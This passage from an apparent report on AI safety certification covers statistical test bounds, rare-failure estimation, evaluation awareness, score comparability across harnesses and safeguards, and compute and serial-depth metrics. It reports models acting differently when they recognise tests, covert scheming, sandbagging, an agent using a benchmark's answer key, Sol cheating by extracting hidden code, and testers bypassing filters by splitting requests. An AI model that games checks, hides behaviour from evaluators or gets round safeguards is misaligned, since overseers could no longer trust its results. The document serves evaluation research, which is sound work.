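- **The system stays the same.** *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, computes exact limits from the binomial distribution, which also works when some runs fail. This is legitimate because the trained policy is a fixed function and each episode has an independent starting point. An agent whose notes carry over from one run to the next does not meet these conditions.
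- **The grader notices every failure.** If it misses half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles.
- **The tasks resemble those in use.** Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely included snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly.
- **Testing does not change the behaviour.** A model that can recognise a test may violate this assumption.

Srivastava's main theorem gives a minimum for the error that a mismatch between test and use can cause. Suppose a trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of inputs in use, and raises the loss (here, the failure rate) by *L* when it appears. After *m* random tests, any method of estimating the deployment risk has, for some model, an expected error of at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. If the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test inputs and a fifth of real ones, and a model fails only and always when it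 appears, this minimum after 1,000 tests is (0.2/4) × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.5 percentage points. The tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing the trigger, in which case the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent for a model that fails 20 per cent of the time in use.

Red-teamers can often find more failures by searching for them than by sampling tasks at random. Srivastava proves that searching doesn't help if the triggers are scattered unpredictably among the inputs, but in that construction they are on average as rare in use as in the tests, and the guaranteed error is tiny. To make triggers both impossible to find and common in use, the paper relies on a cryptographic lock whose key is available only in the deployment environment. Most failures are probably less well hidden, so searching is still worthwhile, but it does not measure how often they occur. *Estimating Rare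 Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

### Whether extrapolation makes this cheaper

Few evaluators can run a test three million times, but most could run it far more often than they do. Safety benchmarks commonly take only one or a few answers to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, first once each and then 10,000 times each. With one answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, as each responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the questions. With 10,000 answers per question, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 74.0 per cent of them and Qwen to 63.9 per cent.

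An automatic judge labelled the answers, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. A judge that mislabelled one harmless answer in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 63 per cent of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9 per cent were flagged, which suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare cases of unwanted behaviour from more common ones. A query's **elicitation probability**, *p*, is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. They convert *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and calculate the share of queries that exceed each score. Among high scores, the logarithm of that share falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it to the much larger number of queries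 expected in use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

This is a useful saving, but a forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten is weaker than a 95 per cent bound. The forecast also depends on the test queries and the real queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they tested misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions rather than with agents carrying out tasks.

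In importance sampling, the evaluator makes an altered copy of the model that fails more often, samples from the copy, and corrects for the alteration by weighting each failure *y* by *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), where *p* and *q* are its probabilities under the original and the copy. If the copy produces a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often, each instance counts as a thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues make the copy by adding a vector to the model's activations, and match ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, they report an average gain of more than 800 times over plain sampling, after accounting for the resources used to make the copy.

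Nobody has shown that the factor of 800 carries over to the eight-hour agent, where it would reduce the 24 million hours to 30,000. The gain is for events defined by the presence of particular tokens, and the largest model that Yang and colleagues used has about 2.6 billion parameters. Both methods also hold the input fixed, so they estimate the risk of one query at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change this risk by several orders of magnitude. If the altered copy rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, the evaluator may also see no such failures and obtain an estimate that is much too low.

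*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare, severe behaviour using only a model's prompts and responses. The method keeps the prompts that produced the most severe behaviour, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach behaviour so severe that only one prompt in a million would produce anything worse. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated the probability of extremely long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

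The method works because length comes in degrees, which makes it possible to measure whether the search is getting closer. There may be no such measure of progress towards an unauthorised deletion. The prompts are also artificial, constructed from another model's token representations, and Eshra and colleagues say that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

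An evaluator could also test the stages of a long task separately and multiply the pass rates. For twenty stages that each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the product is 36 per cent, but this is the pass rate for the whole task only if the stages fail independently. If each stage fails on a different 5 per cent of tasks, no task passes every stage. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) finds the multiplied bound unsafe, while the bound that assumes nothing about independence is often exactly zero.

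These methods can reduce the work needed to study rare failures within a known range of inputs. The larger reductions require activations or weights, so internal access can be valuable even for a purely behavioural certificate. None of the methods provides information about histories that the tests cannot produce.

### When a model can tell a test from use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

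AUC ("area under the curve") is the same measure as the AUROC used for probes. Gemini would rank a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real conversation about 83 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing.

This does not mean that Gemini is right about 83 per cent of transcripts, since its accuracy depends on the score at which a transcript counts as a test and on how common tests are. A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Even if it does behave differently, tests can still catch misbehaviour when recognition is imperfect. A model that spots 60 per cent of tests, and misbehaves whenever it doesn't suspect one, would misbehave in the other 40 per cent and be easy to catch. To escape detection, it would have to behave well at the slightest suspicion, which would mean behaving well in much of its real use too.

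*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent measurements from the developers. Using an interpretability method called Natural Language Autoencoders, Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16 per cent of an evaluation of destructive coding, and under 1 per cent of real conversations whose users had opted in. In an alignment evaluation, roughly 9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts also contained an explicit statement of suspicion that it was being tested.

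Vishwarupe and colleagues infer that models recognise tests much more often than they say so. This may be true, but the 26 and 9 per cent figures cannot establish it because they come from different evaluations. The contrast with real conversations is also hard to interpret, because a coding problem differs from an ordinary chat in many ways besides being a test.

Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research gives better evidence that a model's recognition of a test affects its results. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. *When Evaluation Becomes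 a Side Channel* (2026) describes the general problem that, as long as a test contains some indication that it is a test, behavioural evidence alone cannot rule out a policy that uses this indication.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose to measure the effect directly. The **evaluation differential** for a behaviour is *P*ₜ − *P*_d, where *P*ₜ is its rate in contexts that look like tests and *P*_d is its rate on the same tasks in contexts that look like ordinary use. An average over both kinds of context does not show this difference. One model might show the behaviour in every test-like context and never in ordinary ones, while another shows it half the time in both. The mean of the two rates is 0.5 for each model, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

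The sign of the differential matters to a safety claim because a negative differential means the model schemes more often in use than in tests. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10 per cent in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to confirm it.

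*P*_d is difficult to measure before release because the auditor has to construct contexts that pass for ordinary use, and a capable model may recognise those too. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their audit procedure does not eliminate adaptation by the model. They call a claim "undetermined" if the task has no realistic counterpart outside the test. Many tests for catastrophic behaviour may involve such tasks, because nobody can safely give an agent a real opportunity to escape.

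### Claims that a test record can support

These arguments limit what behavioural tests can establish, but the tests can still show a great deal. Liu accepts that they are useful for debugging and for estimating risk on the distribution of tasks they cover. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient for a **bounded claim**, such as a limit on measured bias or the presence of a capability. They consider it insufficient for claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

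A single genuine success shows that a model can do something, even if the model knew it was being tested. A measured difference in error rates between two groups of users holds for the tested questions and, with proper sampling, for the population of questions from which they were drawn. Passing a behavioural test cannot establish that a model lacks a property, because that claim covers every interaction history that could arise in deployment, and a model that hides the property produces the same test results as one without it.

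Even to show that a model has a capability, a test must be valid. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that in March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was working on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found and used the answer key. Its right answers were no longer good evidence of the research that the benchmark measures. NIST regards cheating on agent benchmarks as a growing problem and recommends developing AI tools that review transcripts to see how a model solved each task. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline-booking tasks.

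Certificates for dangerous capabilities usually have to establish that a model cannot do something, such as help to design a pathogen. This is harder than establishing that it can, which takes only one convincing demonstration. Failing a test does not show that the model lacks the capability if it underperformed on purpose or the evaluators did not find the right prompt. The claim becomes more credible the longer evaluators search with good tools, but the result still reflects how well they searched as much as what the model can do.

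A developer can set out these limits in a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. For deployment A, the developer could claim that the filtered chat service gives harmful medical advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, cite 3,000 independent conversations without a failure, and state that they were sampled from real users' questions. A reviewer could then challenge the sampling without disputing the arithmetic. Seth and Sankarapu accept such safety cases as legitimate evidence for properties of moderate consequence. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) adds that people already find systems useful when they only partly understand the mechanisms. Requiring full understanding would prevent useful certificates for bounded claims without making those certificates more accurate.

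### Assumptions that would turn the record into a certificate

Liu requires claims about deployment to rest on **bridge assumptions**, premises that link the histories in the tests to those in use. Liu names support expansion, structural restrictions and trusted non-behavioural evidence. These could take the following forms for deployment B.

| Bridge assumption | Possible support | How it could fail |
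|---|---|---|
| The tests reach the histories that matter | Longer tests, replayed records of real use, gradual release | The agent meets a situation that nobody anticipated |
| The agent stays within the tested histories | Limits on its tools, memory and running time | A customer removes a limit |
| The model could not have learned the unsafe policy | Training records, knowledge of how such models generalise | Present knowledge of generalisation is too weak |
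| The model behaves the same when tested | Comparison of test-like and realistic contexts, internal measurements | The model recognises the realistic contexts too |
| The system in use is the one that evaluators tested | Version identifiers, rules for retesting | The provider updates the model without notice |

Restricting the agent is often easier than extending the tests, but it makes the agent less useful. If the operator erases the agent's notes every night, the agent never has notes more than 30 days old, so the unsafe policy from the earlier example has no opportunity to fail.

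Internal measurements could support several of the assumptions, but they require assumptions of their own. For example, Srivastava's calculation for probes assumes that their error rates are known and that the evaluator has samples from deployment, which an evaluator lacks before release.

Outsiders cannot currently check the assumption that the tested system is the one in use. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of them fully documented the link between the version evaluators tested and the version customers receive, including which changes would lead to new tests.

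Engineers in other fields have long worked with conditional guarantees. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) verify a software component under assumptions about its environment, then check at run time that those assumptions hold. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* applies a similar idea to AI agents. It defines a certificate that combines a statistical bound, the assumptions behind it, and a scope that ends when the model version or mix of tasks changes.

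A certificate for deployment B in this form might state that version 4.2, with its notes erased every night, deleted no files without permission in 3,000 independent runs on tasks sampled from customers' requests. It could also state, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of unauthorised deletion on such tasks is at most 1 in 1,000 runs, provided that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Software could continuously check the version and the nightly erasure, and suspend the certificate if either changed. Software could not check that last condition in the same way, because it concerns how the agent would have behaved if nobody had been testing it.

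## When two test scores can be compared across deployments

A certificate like the one sketched for deployment B covers one configuration of one system, but regulators and buyers often have to choose between systems or decide whether evidence about one also applies to another. For this they need comparable scores, meaning that equal scores justify the same conclusion about both systems. Many published scores don't meet this condition, even when they are for the same model.

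### Four tests of comparability

Comparability has four parts, and each can fail separately.

1. **Same property.** The score measures the same thing in both systems. A coding score measures programming skill if the model solves the tasks, but not if it finds the answer key. Nor does a safety score measure the same thing if only one of the systems recognises that it is being tested.
2. **Same scale.** A given score stands for the same amount of the property in both systems. This fails if the grader is more lenient towards one of them.
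3. **Matched configuration.** The systems have the same prompts, tools, memory, time limits and safeguards, or the evaluator has measured the effect of any differences and corrected for it.
4. **Equal risk.** If both systems get the same score, their rates of harm in use differ by no more than a stated margin.

Psychologists call the first two conditions **measurement invariance**. A test is invariant if people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, *P*(*X* | *θ*, *g*) = *P*(*X* | *θ*), where *X* is the score, *θ* the trait and *g* the group. A common model of a test item is *X* = *τ* + *λθ* + *ε*, in which *λ* measures how strongly the score depends on the trait, *τ* is a baseline and *ε* is noise. Equal average scores imply equal average traits only if *τ* and *λ* are the same in both groups. An arithmetic test written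 in English has a lower *τ* for pupils who read English badly, so a pupil from that group may be better at arithmetic than a fluent reader with the same score.

For AI systems, the configuration takes the place of the group. Psychologists estimate *τ* and *λ* from many people in each group, whereas an evaluator may have only one model. But the evaluator can run the same model in both configurations and measure how much the score changes, which is much harder to do with a person. Invariance does not guarantee equal risk, however. For example, two accountants with equal scores on a perfectly invariant arithmetic test may differ considerably in honesty.

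### Two models, two versions, two deployments

When two models are compared, it is often unclear whether their scores are on the same scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent turns known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. An attack counts only if it exploits the intended vulnerability, and the model that carried out the attack also judges whether it did. A model that judges leniently would therefore raise its own score.

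Scores for two versions of a model may not be comparable if they come from different system cards, because the test may have changed between cards. Anthropic reruns older models for each new card and warns that their results differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates its evaluations.

Which of two model versions scores higher on the same test can depend on the settings. FrontierCode, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is correct. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored slightly above its predecessor, Fable 5, at low and medium reasoning effort. At higher effort, Fable 5.1 made more small, unrequested changes and scored below Fable 5, although it continued to improve on the criteria for correctness. Because the score reflects both skill and staying within the task, a buyer who cares only about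 skill could choose the wrong version.

When two deployments of one model get different scores, the difference comes mostly from the configuration. Whether to correct for differences in configuration depends on the claim the scores are meant to support. An evaluator should remove the effect of a filter to measure what the weights can do, but leave it in to measure what a customer will experience.

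### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player took with the number that people needed. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

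The main difference was the **harness**, the software that presents tasks to a model, manages its context and tools, and records its answers. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting them off. The two headline scores also came from different reasoning effort settings, with Astra getting 62.7 per cent at "max" and 99.9 per cent at "high".

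| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness changes the score by about 36 percentage points at max effort and about 45 at high effort. It also affects what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning effort. Scores vary by 45 points between the best and worst effort settings with the Standard harness, but by about three with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores so close to 100 have little room to differ.

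OpenAI had already studied the effect of memory on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

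Adding a constant or multiplying by three would not convert scores from one harness to the other. Sol gained 25 points on the public games, and Astra gained between 36 and 80 on the semi-private ones, depending on its reasoning effort. Evaluators have to measure the correction for configuration for each model, on the same tasks.

OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products, because it trains its models to work with retained reasoning. The recommendation benefits OpenAI, but giving every model the same harness does not guarantee comparable scores, since a harness that discards reasoning may handicap some models more than others. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent basis for comparing providers, and now reports both results, clearly labelled. For a certificate about deployment B, the better harness is the one that manages memory as the customer's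 agent does.

Labels showing which harness produced a score are easily lost. OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is about eight times Sol's score, whereas the published comparison made it nearly thirteen times.

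### One set of runs with three time horizons

An evaluator can also get very different scores without changing the harness or running the model again. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its **50% time horizon**, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways from the same data.

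| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

What a score measures depends on how the evaluator counts attempts in which the model cheated. If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how well the model completes tasks within the rules. If it counts as success, the score measures how well the model gets the grader to accept its work by any means, which may matter more to someone worried about an agent that evades controls. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon.

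Each confidence interval is calculated for a single scoring rule, so it excludes uncertainty about which of these treatments to use. The interval for the standard method ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. A certificate that quoted 11.3 hours with its interval would look precise but omit the largest source of uncertainty.

Comparing Sol with another model is also difficult. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. A model that did not cheat but had the same 11.3-hour horizon would have failed the longer tasks because it could not do them, whereas Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. Sol could therefore be more capable despite the equal score. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

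METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. This is a reasonable way to reach a broad judgement, but it would not support a requirement such as "a time horizon below 20 hours", which Sol would meet or fail depending on how cheating is treated.

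### What evaluators leave out of their reports

Readers could make some of these corrections themselves if evaluators published their settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, reported by 30 organisations. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked whether a short list of settings needed to repeat the test had been reported. For ordinary benchmarks, the list contains only the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. For agents, it also includes the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits.

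At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations. None of the results for agents included the plan or the limits, although such choices can affect scores considerably, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, and outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6 per cent.

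A missing setting prevents a reader from checking whether two configurations match, though it does not show that a score is wrong. Even the name of the benchmark can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to a subset called MATH-500. Another developer could report a score on the full set under the same name.

Independent results would help to reveal such problems, but 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 (51.9 per cent). This is worrying, but it does not mean that half of all published scores are unreliable, because these cases are a small and unusual part of the collection and the 5 per cent threshold ignores chance variation. If two evaluators each draw 100 questions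 at random for a model that answers 70 per cent correctly, their scores will differ by more than five points about four times in ten, even if their methods are otherwise identical.

### The same weights behind different safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are deployments of the same weights with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with filters against dangerous uses in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted users have direct access to it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 55.8. The gap is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain some of it, but blocked requests are a plausible cause of the rest.

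A cybersecurity score for Fable would largely measure another model, because on most interfaces a request that triggers the filters goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The filters fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber evaluations, so the company reports no cyber scores for Fable and says Fable's performance is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Without the safeguards, Mythos wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on a test built around the Firefox browser.

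Fable and Opus 4.8 would therefore have nearly equal cyber scores but might not be equally risky. Fable's low score depends on the filters, and someone who got past them would reach a far more capable model. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about 74 hours trying and got no working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a second, weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models to produce comparable results when unaided. These results support confidence in the filters, but a cyber benchmark run through Fable would not measure how hard they are to bypass.

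A safeguard can also make a safety score worse while making the system less dangerous. Anthropic ran its automated audit of misbehaviour with the fallback switched on and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the fallback moved some conversations to a less well-aligned model. But that model was also less able to give serious help with an attack. A regulator who compared only the audit scores could prefer the deployment without the fallback.

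### What changes between deployments A, B and C

For the chat service in deployment A, the prompt matters as well as the filter. Anthropic tested several models on harmful requests, first without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and then with the one used on claude.ai, its consumer service. Both tests left out the additional production filters. With the prompt, the share of harmless responses rose from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent for Fable 5.1 and from 96.34 to 98.54 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored higher without a system prompt, but Fable 5.1 scored higher with the claude.ai prompt, so a test without the prompt would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for the chat service.

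For the agent in **deployment B**, memory alone can multiply a score, as the results for Sol and Astra show, and tools can change the task. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could execute code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who provided the human baseline had no such help.

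Customers may add a second agent to check the first. The checker's own test score is a poor guide to how much protection it adds, because both agents may fail on the same tasks. Two deployments whose agents have equal scores can therefore carry very different risks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports an experiment with 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, they failed together on 90.0 per cent of the missions where either failed. If each agent failed on 5 per cent of missions, this degree of overlap would mean that both failed on about 4.7 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap.

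**Deployment C** differs in numerical precision. Suppliers usually state how many bits they use for each weight, but the software may also round the activations and the **key-value cache**, which stores intermediate results from earlier text so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, point out that deployments with identical weight files can compute different functions if these settings differ. They tested small models, including GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with a fixed amount of memory for the cache. Storing the cache's keys more precisely than its values gave better text prediction and closer agreement with the reference model than the reverse, so two customers with the same weights and cache size could get different answers.

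Rounding can also be harmless. In a toy experiment, Eamaz and Soltanalian tested all 512 possible 3-by-3 grids of two-valued weights, at two levels of activation precision, on all 125 possible inputs. Their figures imply that three of the 1,024 combinations behaved identically on a given task. They could establish this because they tried every input, which nobody can do with a language model.

An unchanged average score is weak evidence that compression did no harm. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 harmful requests, deployment C answers 20 that the original model refused and refuses 20 that the original answered. The refusal rate is the same, but the outcome is worse for 2 per cent of the requests. Eamaz and Soltanalian avoid this problem by measuring **positive damage**, which for each input *x* is the larger of zero and *ℓ*_C(*x*) − *ℓ*₀(*x*), where *ℓ*_C and *ℓ*₀ are the losses of the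 compressed and original models. Improvements on some inputs therefore cannot cancel harm on others.

The paper also derives an upper bound on the average damage, with the loss scaled to run from 0 to 1. If *m* independent test inputs show no damage, and the developer chose among *k* equally weighted ways of compressing the model, the 95 per cent bound is roughly (3 + ln *k*)/*m*. For a single method fixed in advance, this is 3/*m*. With 3,000 test inputs, the bound is therefore 0.1 per cent for a single method, and about 0.19 per cent if the developer used the same inputs to choose among 16. The experiments measured text prediction, so a certifying body would need to repeat them with a loss that counts harmful answers.

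Deployment C also lacks the filter that protects deployment A. To separate the effect of the filter from that of compression, an evaluator could test the original weights without the filter. Suppose the failure rate is 0.5 per cent for deployment A, 5 per cent for the unfiltered original and 6 per cent for deployment C. Removing the filter then accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the difference, and compression accounts for the other 1 point. The customer would learn that adding a filter is likely to help more than buying hardware for the uncompressed model.

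### Ranking models and setting a threshold

Some uses of a score require less comparability than others. A researcher choosing the better of two models needs only the order of the scores to be right, but a certifying body needs the level to be right, because it has to decide whether a model is good enough. A change that keeps the scores in the same order can still move models across a threshold.

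In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo illustrates this with a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. A model that fell from 75 to 62 per cent could have kept its rank, but would have passed a 70 per cent threshold only on the old test. Koyejo warns that rankings can also change when developers train some models more heavily than others for the task being tested, and Fable and Opus 5 changed places when Anthropic added a system prompt.

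A model can have the best score on a test and still not be safe enough. If a regulator allowed at most 1 per cent of responses on Anthropic's test to be harmful, Claude Mythos 5, the best of the five models listed without a system prompt, would fail, because it gave a harmless response 97.09 per cent of the time. On claude.ai, three of the four available models would pass. The regulator would still have to justify the 1 per cent limit. The test consists of requests chosen for being harmful, so its failure rate is not the rate of harm among ordinary users.

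Models with the same score on a general benchmark can also differ in the risk that a threshold is supposed to control. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a score of 61 for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, a general measure from the firm Artificial Analysis. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in attacking software, he gives 100 per cent for Astra and 78.5 for Sol. A rule based on the general index would treat the two models alike, although Astra is much better at attacking software.

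A company that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing, but Koyejo observes that regulators often cannot. They either act after the harm or require standardised evidence beforehand, and developers have an incentive to optimise for whatever threshold the rule contains. A regulator who sets a threshold therefore needs evidence linking the score to harm in actual use, and has to keep checking that link once developers know the threshold.

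## Architecture-level metrics: training compute and opaque serial depth

The EU AI Act already uses a threshold based on training compute rather than test scores. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) to train it. The Act's annexes also require developers to document a model's architecture and number of parameters (for a language model, its weights). Opaque serial depth, a newer metric, is calculated from similar architectural details. It serves a narrower purpose than the compute threshold, giving an upper bound on how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without writing any of it down.

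### What training compute measures

Most language models are **transformers**, a layered design that processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. A common estimate of a transformer's training compute is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would just exceed it.

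Training compute has the same unit for every model and does not depend on prompts or a harness. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can impose duties on a model that nobody can test yet. Under the EU AI Act, a developer above the compute threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would have extra duties in Europe without counting as a frontier model in California. Neither threshold marks a point at which models become dangerous.

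Training compute is a weak proxy for risk because other factors also affect what a model can do. Better data and algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models as developers become more efficient. Training compute also excludes the computation a model does in use, and reasoning effort alone made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3. The safer of two versions of a model may even have the higher training compute, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests takes extra operations.

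Two developers could also spend the same compute on designs that differ greatly in how much of the model's reasoning people can read.

### Why hard problems need written reasoning

Several developers monitor their models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives an architectural reason why this can work. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token of text. If a problem requires more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to do some of the work in text.

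The argument applies only to problems that need many steps in sequence, because a model can do an enormous amount of work in parallel without writing anything. Researchers use the term **monitorability** for how well a reader can tell from the text what a model is doing, which is a separate, empirical question.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measure monitorability with three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the researchers change some prompts, and a classifier has to tell from the chain of thought which ones they changed. In a process test, the model answers a difficult question correctly, and the classifier has to identify the steps the model used. In an outcome-property test, the classifier predicts a property of the final answer. All three tests need a trained model, whereas a developer can calculate opaque serial depth from a model's design.

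### Counting the steps

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind expressed the architectural argument as a number, using a measure from the theory of computation. Simply counting layers would not have worked, because developers disagree about what a layer is.

A **circuit** breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates, connected by wires. In the definition used here, a gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because four pairs can be added at the same time, then two pairs of results, then the last two. Depth is therefore the time the calculation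 would take with an unlimited number of processors running in parallel.

The **circuit depth** of a model is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function as the model and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the output for every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit.

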